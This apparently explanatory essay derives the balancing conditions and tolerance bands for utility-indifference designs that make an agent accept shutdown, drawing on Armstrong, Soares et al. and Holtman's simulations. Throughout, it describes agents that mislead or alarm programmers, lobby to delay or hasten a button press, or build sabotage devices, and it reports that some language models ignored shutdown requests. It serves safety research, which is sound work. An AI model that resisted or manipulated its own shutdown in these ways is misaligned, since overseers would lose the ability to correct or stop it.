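# Exact balancing conditions in utility indifference approaches to corrigibility

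## The shutdown problem and the idea of compensation

Utility indifference is a method from AI safety research for building artificial agents that accept shutdown. An agent that is shut down receives exactly the utility it would have expected from continuing, so it neither gains nor loses by being shut down. Armstrong (2010) set out the idea for events in general in *Utility indifference*, and Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, applied it to an agent with a shutdown button. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction, including shutdown, and does not undermine it.

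The shutdown problem is a small, precise part of corrigibility. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, describes the task as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, tries neither to prevent nor to cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The difficulty is getting one agent to do all of this. An inert agent never interferes with its button, and a capable agent that disregards the button may pursue its goals very well, but neither meets every requirement.

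### Why an agent gains by avoiding shutdown

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent ranks higher. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability that the action leads to each outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who faces a 60 percent chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5 in any weather, getting wet has a utility of 0, and walking dry with free hands has a utility of 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

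If the three numbers are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the advice reverses. The choice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. Adding the same constant to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive factor, changes no choice. Compensation for shutdown can change choices because it adds a constant to only some of the outcomes.

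An agent that maximises expected utility usually has a reason to stay switched on. The AI researcher Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess: it plays none once it is off, so it should try to stay on. Stuart Russell's version, which Thornley quotes, is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". No survival instinct comes into it. As *The Off-Switch Game* explains, the incentive follows from maximising expected utility, since a robot that is off cannot achieve whatever objective it has. Omohundro allows for exceptions, such as the goal of turning oneself off, but regards them as irrelevant to most real systems. (To say that such an agent "prefers" or "wants" something means only that one option has the higher expected utility.)

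Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied agents that move between states and collect a reward in each, with shutdown as a state that has no exit. They proved that in many such environments most reward functions favour keeping options open, and shutdown closes nearly all of them. "Most" here means that if the rewards in any reward function are shuffled among the states, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the action with more options as favour the action with fewer. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an actual agent maximises its own rewards, not shuffled copies of them, so the count is of little use in predicting what that agent will do. In a companion paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) adds that an agent may also value human preferences, and may treat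 a request to shut down as evidence that carrying on would do harm.

These objections count against the claim that advanced AI will probably resist shutdown. They matter less when testing a particular design, because designers want a shutdown button for the case in which they have got the agent's goals wrong, and in that case they cannot rely on those goals to make the agent respect the button. Language models are not explicit utility maximisers, but they too sometimes fail to stop. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded tasks and found that none of seven models complied every time.

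### The three-step model

Soares and colleagues reduce the problem to three steps:

1. The agent takes a first action, *a*₁.
2. The programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation, *o*, which includes whether they pressed it. The observation may carry other news too, such as the result of a coin toss.
3. The agent takes a second action, *a*₂.

The agent's probability for each possible observation depends on its first action, so that action can change the chance that the button is pressed. Utility, U(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂), depends on the first action, the observation and the second action. For every combination of first action and observation, the agent finds the second action with the highest utility. It then picks the first action with the highest expected utility, given those later choices. Most of the trouble arises with the first action, when the agent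 could disable the button, deceive the programmers or build a machine that has no button.

The design uses two utility functions. The normal utility, U_N, is the programmers' first attempt at writing down their goals, and the agent pursues it as long as the shutdown button is not pressed. Soares and colleagues treat U_N as untrusted. The shutdown utility, U_S, applies after the button is pressed. In its simplest form, it assigns a high constant to any second action that counts as shutting down and a lower constant to any other. Soares and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic to assume the programmers have a satisfactory U_S. For example, an agent partway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it abandoned its machinery at once, but if it first dismantled everything it had built, parts of the agent would have to keep running for days.

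The programmers must combine U_N and U_S into a single function U. Soares and colleagues set five requirements for it, which they call desiderata:

1. After a press, the agent does best by shutting down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself or to bring about a press in some other way.
4. The agent has an incentive to build other agents, including its own successors, only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
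5. In all other respects the agent maximises U_N.

Some statements of the problem omit requirements from this list. Thornley's three-part statement leaves out the fourth, as does the very similar one in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). Thorstad drops the third, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) starts from all five. The choice of list affects which designs pass, since a design can satisfy the three-part version and still produce a subagent (another program that the agent builds or delegates to) that ignores the button.

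### Why a change of goals is not enough

The obvious way to combine the two functions, using U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does, goes wrong in the following example. An agent packs boxes in a warehouse, and U_N is the number of boxes it packs. If it starts work immediately, it expects to pack 100 boxes in the absence of a press, and it puts the chance of a press at 50 percent. It could instead first mislead the programmers about how things are going, which would cut the chance of a press to 10 percent, or alarm them, which would raise it to 90 percent. Either action would take the same amount of time and mean packing 10 fewer boxes.

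Suppose that U_S gives 20 for shutting down and 0 for carrying on after a press. Getting on with the work has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. Misleading the programmers has 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 20 = 83. The agent therefore gives up ten boxes to keep its button unpressed. Raising the reward for shutdown to 300 reverses the problem, as the expected utilities show:

| Utility for shutting down | Get on with the work | Mislead the programmers | Alarm the programmers |
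|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | **60** | 83 | 27 |
| 100 | **100** | 91 | 99 |
| 300 | **200** | 111 | 279 |

In every row the agent would shut down promptly if the programmers pressed the button, so the first requirement holds throughout. The second fails in the top row and the third in the bottom row. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that for any costly action that makes a press less likely, some reward for shutdown is low enough to make the action worthwhile, and for any costly action that makes a press more likely, some reward is high enough. The high reward worries them because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm to get the programmers to press it.

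It matters that compensation adds a constant to only some outcomes. Taken alone, U_S ranks the second actions the same way whether shutting down is worth 20 or 300, so a programmer who looked only at behaviour after the press would see no difference. The number matters once U_S and U_N are combined in one utility function, because the agent can then compare a world with a press to a world without one.

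Honest work comes out best only in the middle row. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an online explanation of the 2015 paper, applies the same reasoning to casino bets. A gambler has an even chance of $100 or $10, worth $55 on average. The casino offers to raise the chance of the larger prize to 75 percent if the gambler accepts $90 in place of $100. The new bet is worth $70, so the gambler should take it. If both prizes are $100, however, the gambler has no reason to give up money to shift the odds. Cutting one prize to $90 in return for a 75 percent chance of the other would replace a certain $100 with a bet worth $97.50.

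### Compensation

In Armstrong's original scenario, a person sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The threat alone does not solve much, since it gives the AI a reason to seize the detonator first. One could remove that reason by making destruction worth as much to the AI as successful defection. But the designers would need to know how much utility the AI assigned to defection, and if they knew that, they would set it to zero or minus infinity and not need the detonator.

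Armstrong avoids this problem by adjusting the utility function with respect to a chosen event, without having to understand the rest of the function. The method groups possible worlds that share the same history up to the event. For each world in which the event then happens, it subtracts the average utility of the worlds in that group where the event happens and adds the average utility of those where it does not. This preserves the differences in utility between better and worse ways for the event to turn out, but shifts their average to exactly the point at which the agent is indifferent to whether the event occurs.

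Armstrong wanted the event to be something like a quantum measurement, partly so that its probability would stay fixed. A shutdown button is different because programmers press it in response to what they see the agent do. Soares and colleagues still applied the method to the button, by adding a compensating term, *f*, to U_S. The term depends on the agent's first action because a fixed amount would not keep the agent indifferent. An agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery has a new reason to avoid shutdown unless the compensation rises with its prospects. In the warehouse example, when the term depends on the first action, misleading or alarming the programmers is worth 90 and honest work is worth 100, whether or not they press the button.

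It also matters when the compensation is calculated. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which examines robots that learn their reward from a human, considers a naive version that compensates the robot with the value it would expect once it has reached the point where the button comes into play. Such a robot may still gain by avoiding that point.

### Exact balance as a knife-edge

A knife-edge condition holds only at one exact value, so any deviation breaks it. If two petrol stations across the road from each other charge the same price, a driver who cares only about cost is indifferent between them. If one cuts its price by a tenth of a cent per litre, the driver prefers that one. Thornley makes the general point that when an agent is indifferent between two options, improving or worsening either always creates a strict preference. Indifference to the shutdown button is also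 a knife-edge condition. If the agent expects a utility of 100 from carrying on and 99.99 from shutdown, it prefers that nobody press the button.

A preference can be too weak to act on, as when a driver will not cross a busy road to save four cents on a tank of fuel. Soares and colleagues say in a footnote that compensation close to the exact value may be enough when manipulation takes substantial resources. The fewer resources manipulation takes, the closer the compensation has to be to the exact value. The tolerance band is the range of compensation within which the agent would gain too little from manipulation to make up for the resources it uses.

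Anyone testing such a construction therefore needs to know how wrong the balance can be before the agent interferes with its button, and what still goes wrong when the balance is exact, since exact balance does not secure all five requirements. Soares and colleagues show that their exactly balanced agent will not give up even the smallest amount of U_N to ensure that the machines it builds obey a shutdown command. It can also gain by arranging for a press whenever its luck turns bad.

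Such a test is needed mainly by people who write or review corrigibility proposals, and new proposals are still appearing. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists an agent stably indifferent to correction among the unsolved design problems. Soares and colleagues offered the three-step model as a toy model. They did not expect anyone to build a real agent with a shutdown button this way, and they thought it quite likely that the framework researchers eventually adopt for corrigibility would look nothing like a combination of U_N and U_S.

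## Writing the balancing condition down

Any claim that an agent is indifferent to its shutdown button assumes that two expected utilities are equal. Testing the claim requires writing out that equation, including which two quantities the designer compares, who computes the compensating term, when they compute it, and whose probabilities they use. In the warehouse example, "shutdown is worth as much as carrying on" might mean that shutdown is worth 100 boxes, as the programmers estimated before the agent started, or the number of boxes the agent expects on the day. These numbers agree at first but can differ once a conveyor belt breaks.

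### A payment chosen in advance

The simplest construction pays the agent a constant for shutting down. Soares and colleagues set the constant, *c*, to the largest normal utility that any choice of actions could bring if nobody presses the button:

*c* = the maximum of U_N(*a*₁, no press, *a*₂) over all *a*₁ and *a*₂

In the warehouse, *c* is 100. The two sides are equal only after the best first action. For example, an agent that has misled the programmers expects 90 if nobody presses the button and 100 if somebody does. The gap is harmless because no first action can raise either value above 100.

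Before switching the agent on, the programmers have to calculate *c* from their own forecast of what it can achieve, and Soares and colleagues warn that the programmers may not know the expected U_N at that point. Koen Holtman shows in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* how small the margin for error is. In the simulation, an agent runs a car factory, and after six time steps people press a button to stop the production of petrol cars. A petrol car earns the agent 2 before the press and −2 after it, and an electric car earns 1. At each step the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or a later press.

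Holtman then varied the reward for an electric car after the press. At 0.5, 1 and 1.5 the agent lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5, 3 and 3.5 it lobbied for an earlier one. Only a reward of 2, the same as for a petrol car before the press, stopped the lobbying. This was an easy case, because the factory built the same number of cars at every step and Holtman set the rewards. Waiting for better information does not help either, because if people choose the reward only when they press the button, the agent can lobby them about that choice.

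### A correction for each history

Armstrong's 2010 method replaces the single constant with a separate correction for each class H of worlds that share one history up to an event X. The event comes out as 1 with probability *p* and as 0 with probability 1 − *p*, which splits H into H₁ and H₀. Let avg(H₁) and avg(H₀) be the average utilities of the two parts, weighted by the agent's initial probabilities. The corrected utility function, *v*, differs from the original, *u*, only for a world *w* in H₁:

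*v*(*w*) = *u*(*w*) − avg(H₁) + avg(H₀)

Suppose that in one history shutdown is equally likely to leave the warehouse tidy (utility 20) or with a crate in the aisle (utility 10), while carrying on is worth 100 on average. Shutdown averages 15, so the correction adds 85 to both shutdown worlds, making them worth 105 and 95. Shutdown is now also worth 100 on average, and a tidy shutdown is still worth 10 more than one that leaves a crate in the aisle.

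The average of *v* over H₁ is avg(H₁) − avg(H₁) + avg(H₀) = avg(H₀). The average over H₀, where utilities are unchanged, is also avg(H₀). The expected utility of the whole class is then *p* × avg(H₀) + (1 − *p*) × avg(H₀) = avg(H₀), which does not depend on *p*. Learning something before X happens does not change this, because the worlds in a class are identical up to that point, so new information rules out either all of them or none. The agent therefore makes the same decisions before X whatever the value of *p*.

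No agent can tell every history apart, and still less can a human checker. Armstrong therefore adds a refinement lemma: if the balance holds in each class, it also holds in any union of classes. The proof needs X to be independent of everything that comes before it. Each class then contributes to the two sides in the same ratio, *p* to 1 − *p*, so both sides weight the classes alike. (The printed paper has *p* − 1 in two places where it needs 1 − *p*, which does not affect the result.)

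An example shows why independence matters. Suppose two histories are equally likely, and carrying on is worth 100 in one and 20 in the other. If X is equally likely to be 1 in both, a joint correction values shutdown at 60. Separate corrections value it at 100 and 20, which also average 60, so an agent that later learns to tell the histories apart can switch to separate corrections without contradicting the joint one. Now suppose X is 1 when programmers press a button, which they do 90 percent of the time in the good history and 10 percent of the time in the bad one. The joint correction values shutdown at 28, the average value of carrying on when they don't press, while the separate corrections average 92 over the cases where they do.

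The lemma also gives outsiders a test. If they have a cruder version of the agent's utility function that humans can understand, they can pick any group of histories and check whether the two averages agree.

Setting X by Armstrong's quantum measurement, or possibly by a coin toss in a chaotic environment, would provide the independence the lemma needs. It would also keep avg(H₀) defined. If the agent could work out in advance that X cannot be 0, avg(H₀) would be an average over impossible worlds, and computing it would mean dividing zero by zero.

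Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, puts such an event behind a shutdown button. Pressing the button sends a signal along a wire, where a random event almost always lets it through but on rare occasions blocks it. The equation compares these two outcomes and does not involve the programmers' decision to press. When the button is pressed, the agent nearly always shuts down, but it values shutting down exactly as much as it would value carrying on in the rare case where the signal is blocked.

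Armstrong's 2015 paper extends the method to an agent that changes its goals on command. When the signal arrives, the agent's utility becomes

U_S − E[U_S | signal passes] + E[U_N | signal blocked]

plus constants left over from earlier changes. Here E[ … | … ] is the expected value of the first item given the second. Armstrong proves that the agent maximises U_N before the change and U_S after it, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. The formula needs utilities that are bounded, or at least an agent that can produce only a bounded amount.

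One consequence looks odd. Suppose the agent can raise U_N by 5 now or by 6 later, and knows that its goals will have changed by then. It waits, and never collects the 6, because it chooses by E[U_N | signal blocked], and if the signal were blocked it would still be pursuing U_N and could collect the 6 later.

In 2010 Armstrong thought humans were unlikely to manage the sorting into classes and the AI was much better suited to it. Delegating the sorting to the AI is potentially dangerous, however, because the AI would be revising both itself and its picture of the world. As a remedy, he suggested coding the correction centrally as a simple filter on the utility function, where people could check it.

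### The term f and its three theorems

Soares and colleagues drop the random event and compare a press with no press directly. Their combined utility function is

- U_N(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) if the observation *o* shows no press,
- U_S(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) + *f*(*a*₁) if it shows a press,

and the compensating term is

*f*(*a*₁) = E[U_N | no press; *a*₁] − E[U_S | press; *a*₁]

The expression after the semicolon is the agent's first action. The first half of *f* is a bonus that makes up for the normal utility the agent loses by shutting down, and the second half is a penalty that takes away what it would gain from U_S. If shutting down is worth 20 in the warehouse, *f* is 80 after honest work and 70 after misleading the programmers. If shutting down is worth 300, the two values are −200 and −210. In each case, the agent gets the same utility whether or not the button is pressed.

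The agent computes *f* from its own probabilities, once for each first action that it considers and before it knows whether anyone will press. (With more than three steps, it needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history.)

At first sight the definition is circular. The two expectations depend on the agent's second action, which the agent chooses by maximising U, and U contains *f*. The circle breaks because *f* depends only on the first action. Once somebody has pressed the button, *f*(*a*₁) adds the same amount to every second action still open to the agent, so it cannot change which is best. One can therefore compute things in this order:

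1. For each first action and each observation, find the best second action, by U_N if there was no press and by U_S if there was.
2. Use those choices to work out the two expectations, and subtract to get *f*(*a*₁).
3. Compare the first actions by their expected U.

Three results follow, which Soares and colleagues number Theorems 3 to 5.

Theorem 3 shows that after a press, the agent chooses its second action exactly as a U_S-maximiser would. The options differ only in U_S, because *f*(*a*₁) is the same for all of them. The second action therefore doesn't depend on *f*, which removes the circularity in defining *f*.

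**Theorem 4: if one first action has a higher expected U_N given no press than another, the agent prefers it.** Let v_N(*a*₁) stand for E[U_N | no press; *a*₁]. If nobody presses, U is simply U_N, so its expectation is v_N(*a*₁). If somebody does, the expectation is

E[U_S | press; *a*₁] + *f*(*a*₁) = E[U_S | press; *a*₁] + v_N(*a*₁) − E[U_S | press; *a*₁] = v_N(*a*₁)

Both branches are worth v_N(*a*₁). The expected utility of the first action is therefore *q* × v_N(*a*₁) + (1 − *q*) × v_N(*a*₁) = v_N(*a*₁) for any probability *q* of a press. So the agent will not give up any v_N just to change *q*.

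**Theorem 5.** The agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if it were certain that nobody will press the button. If nobody presses it, the agent also chooses its second action as a U_N-maximiser would. The first part holds because the agent ranks first actions by v_N, as that maximiser does. The second holds because U equals U_N when nobody presses the button.

Indifference changes only the agent's values, not its beliefs. Under Theorem 5, the agent may put the chance of a press at 99 percent and still plan as if it were zero. Armstrong had considered making an AI believe that nobody would ever push its button, but rejected the idea because that proposition is hard to define in basic terms and planting false beliefs in a possible superintelligence could have dangerous, unpredictable effects.

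Conditioning on "no press" also shifts the agent's probabilities towards whatever else tends to be true when nobody presses the button, which is how the agent comes to manage the news.

The condition fails when the agent is certain the button will be pressed, because probabilities conditional on no press are then undefined. Holtman ran into this when adapting *f* to the car factory, where the agent could predict the press with certainty. The simulator substituted zero for the undefined quantity, and the agent lobbied to delay the press.

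Holtman then removed both conditions from the formula. The agent stopped lobbying when its influence was weak, but when its influence was strong it lobbied for an earlier press. The formula looked balanced but wrongly included the step just before the press. That step's nine petrol cars were worth 2 each under one reward function and −2 each under the other. The difference between the totals was a bonus of 36, and because the agent discounts later rewards, the bonus was worth more if the press came sooner.

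### Terms computed at the moment of change

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe several methods for agents that act over many steps. Their running example is a robot at a concert that gives wristbands at the door to people old enough to drink and later serves at the bar. At the door, it loses 1 if it asks for identification. A human checks its wristband decision one time in a hundred, and it loses 1 if the check finds an error. At the bar, it gains 1 for serving somebody with a wristband and loses 1 for serving somebody without one. Half the guests are adults, and judging age by looks is right two times in three. The robot gets about 0.50 per guest if it gives wristbands only to guests who look adult and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone, so it gives them to everyone.

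Some of Armstrong and O'Rourke's methods need no balance because they rely on what they call an unriggable event, one whose probability the agent cannot change by any course of action. The exact utility *c* that the agent receives for shutdown matters only if the agent can influence the press. If the chance of a press is fixed at 50 percent, honest work is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5*c* and slower work 0.5 × 90 + 0.5*c*, so honest work is better for every *c*. They prove more generally that an agent that receives a constant whenever an unriggable event occurs acts as if the event were impossible.

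If the real event is riggable, the designer can substitute one that is not. In the policy counterfactual, the robot's reward depends on whether a guest would have a wristband if the robot always checked identification. That depends only on the guest's age, so handing out extra wristbands gains the robot nothing. But humans then can't use the actual event to control the robot, as a shutdown button is meant to allow. The causal counterfactual restores this control by using a pair of unriggable events that the agent cannot tell apart from the real event and its absence, such as a rare human check finding an adult or a minor. Once the real event is certain whatever the agent does, the agent pursues the reward that goes with it.

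Their remaining method, the corrective reward, is a balance in the full sense. An agent pursues a reward R until time *t* and a different reward R′ afterwards. Just after the change it receives

C = V\*(R) − V(R′)

where V\*(R) is the most it could have expected under the old reward from that point, and V(R′) is what it does expect under the new one. Before the change, the agent expects V(R′) from its new reward and V\*(R) − V(R′) from the correction. The V(R′) terms cancel, so the agent does best by pursuing R. After the change, C is a sum that no later action can alter, so the agent pursues R′.

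If the robot switches from its door reward to its bar reward in this way, only the door reward counts when it hands out wristbands. It loses an average of 1/200 per guest if it bands everyone and 1/300 if it bands only those who look adult, so it bands only the guests who look adult. Later it serves whoever has a wristband.

Armstrong and O'Rourke note that in the exact version, an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting C, so it has no incentive to keep the correction. They suggest subtracting slightly less than V(R′), which they expect to make the correction more stable.

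Holtman uses nearly the same difference for a button. In the step when somebody presses it, the agent receives

*f*_c = V(R_N) − V(R_S)

where R_N and R_S are the normal and shutdown rewards. Both values run forward from the state the world is in at the press, and neither depends on a condition such as "given no press", so nothing is undefined when the agent foresees the press. In the car factory, this term stopped the lobbying at each of the five levels of influence that Holtman compared, from 0.2 to 5 time steps gained or lost per lobbying action. It also produced some odd investments. In one run the agent stopped work at step six to double the capacity of its petrol line, although it could predict that the press would come before it had used the new capacity even once.

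Holtman's proof of this agent's corrigibility requires three conditions. The agent's best action must always leave its reward function intact, the rewards it counts must not depend on which of the functions it is carrying, and the world must not react to which one it is carrying. If the third condition fails, the agent can gain by building a device that detects R_S inside it and then sabotages production. The device lowers V(R_S), which the formula subtracts, so the agent's total goes up. A revised term makes the second and third conditions unnecessary, but the agent must still preserve its reward function.

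*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes Holtman's method as cancelling the expected impact of a goal update. It proposes a different construction that designers can apply to any goal and that works even when the agent knows about the construction. This construction meets four of the five requirements of Soares and colleagues, and an extension addresses the requirement about subagents.

### Fixed and computed compensation

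These constructions differ most in whether the compensation is a number someone supplies or a difference the agent computes. The constant *c* and the reward of 2 for an electric car are supplied, so they may or may not balance the two sides, and this can change while the agent runs. The terms *f*, C and *f*_c are computed. Each adds exactly what one side is missing, so the two sides are equal whatever the agent believes.

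This agreement need only hold by the agent's own estimate, because the agent's expectations determine whether it interferes with its button, even when they are wrong. The definition in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* bases the payment on what the agent expects "on its own estimation". Armstrong and O'Rourke likewise insist on using the agent's model of the world where it differs from the true one. Suppose the warehouse agent expects to pack 100 boxes, but because of a fault it does not know about it will pack only 60. If the payment for shutdown were 60, the agent would resist the press. If the payment were 100, as the agent itself would calculate, it would have no reason to resist.

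The objection that indifference is a knife-edge condition therefore applies fully to a fixed compensation term. A computed term adjusts as the agent's prospects change, so the objection that no programmer could guess the right number refutes only the fixed version.

However, a computed term balances by definition only if it uses the same quantities that the agent uses to choose its actions. If a separate program estimates *f*, or the agent reuses a value from an hour ago or rounds the two sides differently, the term is in effect a supplied number again, and its accuracy has to be checked.

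People can read a fixed payment as a number and know that it will not change with the agent's opinions. To check a computed term, they would need the agent's expectations, or at least a simplified version of them, as in Armstrong's check on groups of histories. A fixed payment also leaves the agent with something to lose if the shutdown goes badly, whereas the penalty half of *f* cancels that loss.

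| Construction | What it makes equal | Who sets the term, and when | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant *c* (Soares and colleagues) | Reward for shutdown and the best U_N without a press | Programmers, before the start | A forecast that is right and stays right |
| Correction for each history (Armstrong, 2010) | Average utility of the two outcomes of X | The agent or a coded filter, from initial probabilities | An event whose probability the agent cannot change |
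| Change of goals on a signal (Armstrong, 2015) | U_S if the signal passes and U_N if it is blocked | The agent, when the signal arrives | Bounded utility and a small chance of blocking |
| *f*(*a*₁) (Soares and colleagues) | U_S after a press and U_N without one | The agent, for each first action | A press that is neither certain nor impossible |
| Corrective reward C (Armstrong and O'Rourke) | Future value under the new and old rewards | The agent, just after the change | Values from the agent's own model |
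| *f*_c (Holtman) | Future value under R_S and R_N | The agent, at the press | A reward function that the agent preserves, and a world that does not react to which one it carries |

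## How much error the balance tolerates

The compensation for shutdown need not be exact if the agent would lose more utility by interfering with the button than it could gain. Soares and colleagues proved that a fixed compensation can be too low or too high, and their proof contains a formula for the lower limit. Adding the matching formula for the upper limit gives the tolerance band.

### The lower limit

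Suppose an agent receives a fixed utility *c* for shutting down after a press. It can get on with its work, or it can do something that makes a press less likely, such as misleading the programmers. Its choice depends on *c* and on these quantities:

- v_N(work) and v_N(prevent), the normal utility of each action if nobody presses the button
- *k*, the cost of prevention, which is v_N(work) − v_N(prevent)
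- *p*, the chance that nobody presses the button if the agent gets on with its work
- *d*, the amount by which prevention reduces the chance of a press

The expected utilities are

- work: *p* × v_N(work) + (1 − *p*) × *c*
- prevent: (*p* + *d*) × v_N(prevent) + (1 − *p* − *d*) × *c*

Subtracting the value of working from the value of preventing leaves

*d* × (v_N(prevent) − *c*) − *p* × *k*

The term with *d* is what prevention gains the agent, an extra chance of getting v_N(prevent) instead of *c*. The term with *k* is what prevention wastes, because with probability *p* nobody would have pressed the button anyway. The agent therefore prevents the press when

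*c* < v_N(prevent) − *p* × *k* / *d*

Theorem 1 of Soares and colleagues states only that such a threshold exists. The formula comes from their proof.

Suppose the task is worth 100 and the chance of a press is 10 percent, so *p* is 0.9. Prevention removes that chance entirely, so *d* is 0.1, and it lowers the agent's utility by 1. The threshold is 99 − 0.9 × 1 / 0.1 = 90. If the compensation for a press is 90, working without interfering is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 90 = 99, the same as the certain 99 from prevention. The programmers can therefore set the compensation too low by as much as 10 before the agent gains by interfering. If prevention lowers the agent's utility by only 0.01, the threshold is 99.99 − 0.09 = 99.90, and the compensation can be too low by only 0.10.

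### The upper limit

Theorem 2 covers payments that are too high. Soares and colleagues note only that its proof mirrors the proof of Theorem 1, but the formula is easy to write out. Let *d* now be the amount by which an action raises the chance of a press, and let *k* be the cost of that action. The agent causes a press when

*c* > v_N(cause) + *p* × *k* / *d*

If alarming the programmers raises the chance of a press from 10 to 20 percent and costs 1, the threshold is 99 + 0.9 × 1 / 0.1 = 108. This table gives both limits for three costs:

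| Cost of influence | Agent prevents a press if *c* is below | Agent causes a press if *c* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 108 |
| 0.1 | 99 | 100.8 |
| 0.01 | 99.90 | 100.08 |

The margin for error is smaller on the upper side because the agent receives the same compensation after a press however much utility it gave up to cause one. That loss affects the agent only if nobody presses the button, so it matters less when the action is more likely to cause a press. If alarming the programmers raised the chance of a press to 60 percent, still at a loss of 1, the upper limit would fall from 108 to 100.8.

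An agent that can press its own button with certainty never bears the cost, so it presses whenever *c* is above 100, even if pressing would ruin its work. With prevention still costing 1, the band then runs from 90 to 100, and the balanced payment of 100 lies at its upper edge. Programmers who are unsure of their estimate would do better to aim for about 95.

### What narrows the band

Each limit's distance from 100 is proportional to the cost of influence, which is the arithmetic behind the footnote by Soares and colleagues on cheap manipulation. If influence costs nothing, both limits equal 100 and the balance tolerates no error.

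The band also narrows as a press becomes more likely. If the agent can rule out a press by giving up 1 unit of utility, the lower limit on the compensation is 0 when the chance of a press is 1 percent, 90 at 10 percent and 98 at 50 percent. An agent that sees no sign of an impending press may therefore pass a test with compensation that would be too low when the programmers are about to press the button.

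When the agent can influence the button in several ways, the limit depends on the method that loses the least utility per unit change in the probability of a press. Testers who miss that method will overestimate the band of tolerable error, even if they measure many others.

In Holtman's car factory simulation, the seven tested rewards for an electric car were 0.5 apart, too far to show the width of the band around 2 in which the agent doesn't lobby. The width can be roughly calculated. Each lobbying step gave up one petrol car, worth 2, and moved the button press by 0.6 of a time step. Moving the press by a whole step changes the agent's total by 10 times the gap between 2 and the reward for an electric car. Ignoring discounting, lobbying therefore increases the total when 6 times that gap is more than 2, so when the reward is below about 1.67 or above about 2.33. This fits the simulation,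 where the agent lobbied at 1.5 and 2.5.

### A payment that drifts

A fixed compensation term that starts out balanced can become unbalanced even if no one changes it. Adding numbers to the lottery example from Soares and colleagues shows how large the imbalance can get.

Suppose the warehouse agent holds a lottery ticket with a 1 percent chance of paying for equipment that would let it pack 1,090 boxes. Otherwise it will pack 90. Its expected output is 0.99 × 90 + 0.01 × 1,090 = 100 boxes, so the programmers set the compensation for shutdown at 100, which is exactly right before the draw.

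After the draw, the value set for shutdown is wrong whether the ticket wins or loses. If the ticket wins, carrying on is worth 1,090 boxes and shutdown is still worth 100. With a 10 percent chance of a press, the agent would give up as many as 99 boxes to rule the press out. If the ticket loses, as it nearly always does, carrying on is worth 90 boxes, 10 fewer than shutdown. The agent would then give up as many as 12.5 boxes to raise the chance of a press from 10 to 60 percent.

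Ordinary news has the same effect on a smaller scale. The programmers could reset the payment regularly, but this works only if the agent's prospects stay within the tolerance band between resets.

*Absolutist AI* (2023) calls this kind of indifference nearly impossible to balance and problematic to stipulate, and recommends agents that follow duties instead of maximising expected value. "Nearly impossible" seems fair for a fixed payment when the agent can easily exert influence and often receives new information. A computed compensating term avoids the drift, but it may contain its own errors.

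### Errors in a computed term

Suppose that, because of a fault, the agent receives *f* + *e* after a press instead of the correct compensating term *f*, where *e* is a constant error. If nobody presses the button after a first action *a*₁, the agent expects v_N(*a*₁). If somebody does, it expects v_N(*a*₁) + *e*. With *q*(*a*₁) as the chance of a press, the expected utility is

(1 − *q*(*a*₁)) × v_N(*a*₁) + *q*(*a*₁) × (v_N(*a*₁) + *e*) = v_N(*a*₁) + *q*(*a*₁) × *e*

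With no error, this is v_N(*a*₁), as in Theorem 4. With an error, the agent's expected utility depends on the chance of a press. It will give up as much as |*e*| × *d* of normal utility to change that chance by *d*, making a press more likely if *e* is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The agent's motive to influence the button is proportional to the error in its compensation. An agent that receives 10 units of utility too little for shutdown will sacrifice up to 1 unit to remove a 10 percent chance of a press. If it receives 1 unit too little, it will sacrifice up to 0.1, and if it receives 0.01 too little, up to 0.001. Any departure from the knife-edge gives the agent a preference about whether the button is pressed, but within the tolerance band, acting on that preference is not worthwhile.

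A computed term tolerates a larger excess than a fixed one. Because *f* includes v_N(*a*₁), interference lowers the agent's utility whether or not a press follows. In the earlier example, where the agent could give up 1 unit of utility to raise the chance of a press from 10 to 60 percent, a fixed term could be at most 0.8 too high, while a computed term could be 2 too high.

In one of his simulations, Holtman modeled a factory where the agent could also build a second production line, and deliberately scaled the correction down to 90 percent of its proper value. The agent spent seven time steps lobbying for a later button press with no correction, two with the 90 percent correction, and none with the full correction.

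The formula assumes that the error is the same for every action. If the error varies between actions, the agent can gain without changing the chance of a press. Suppose two plans are equally productive and each carries a 10 percent chance of a press, but the term is 5 too high under one of them. That plan is worth 0.5 more, so the agent chooses it. Estimates learned from data are likely to have uneven errors.

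### Influence that pays for itself

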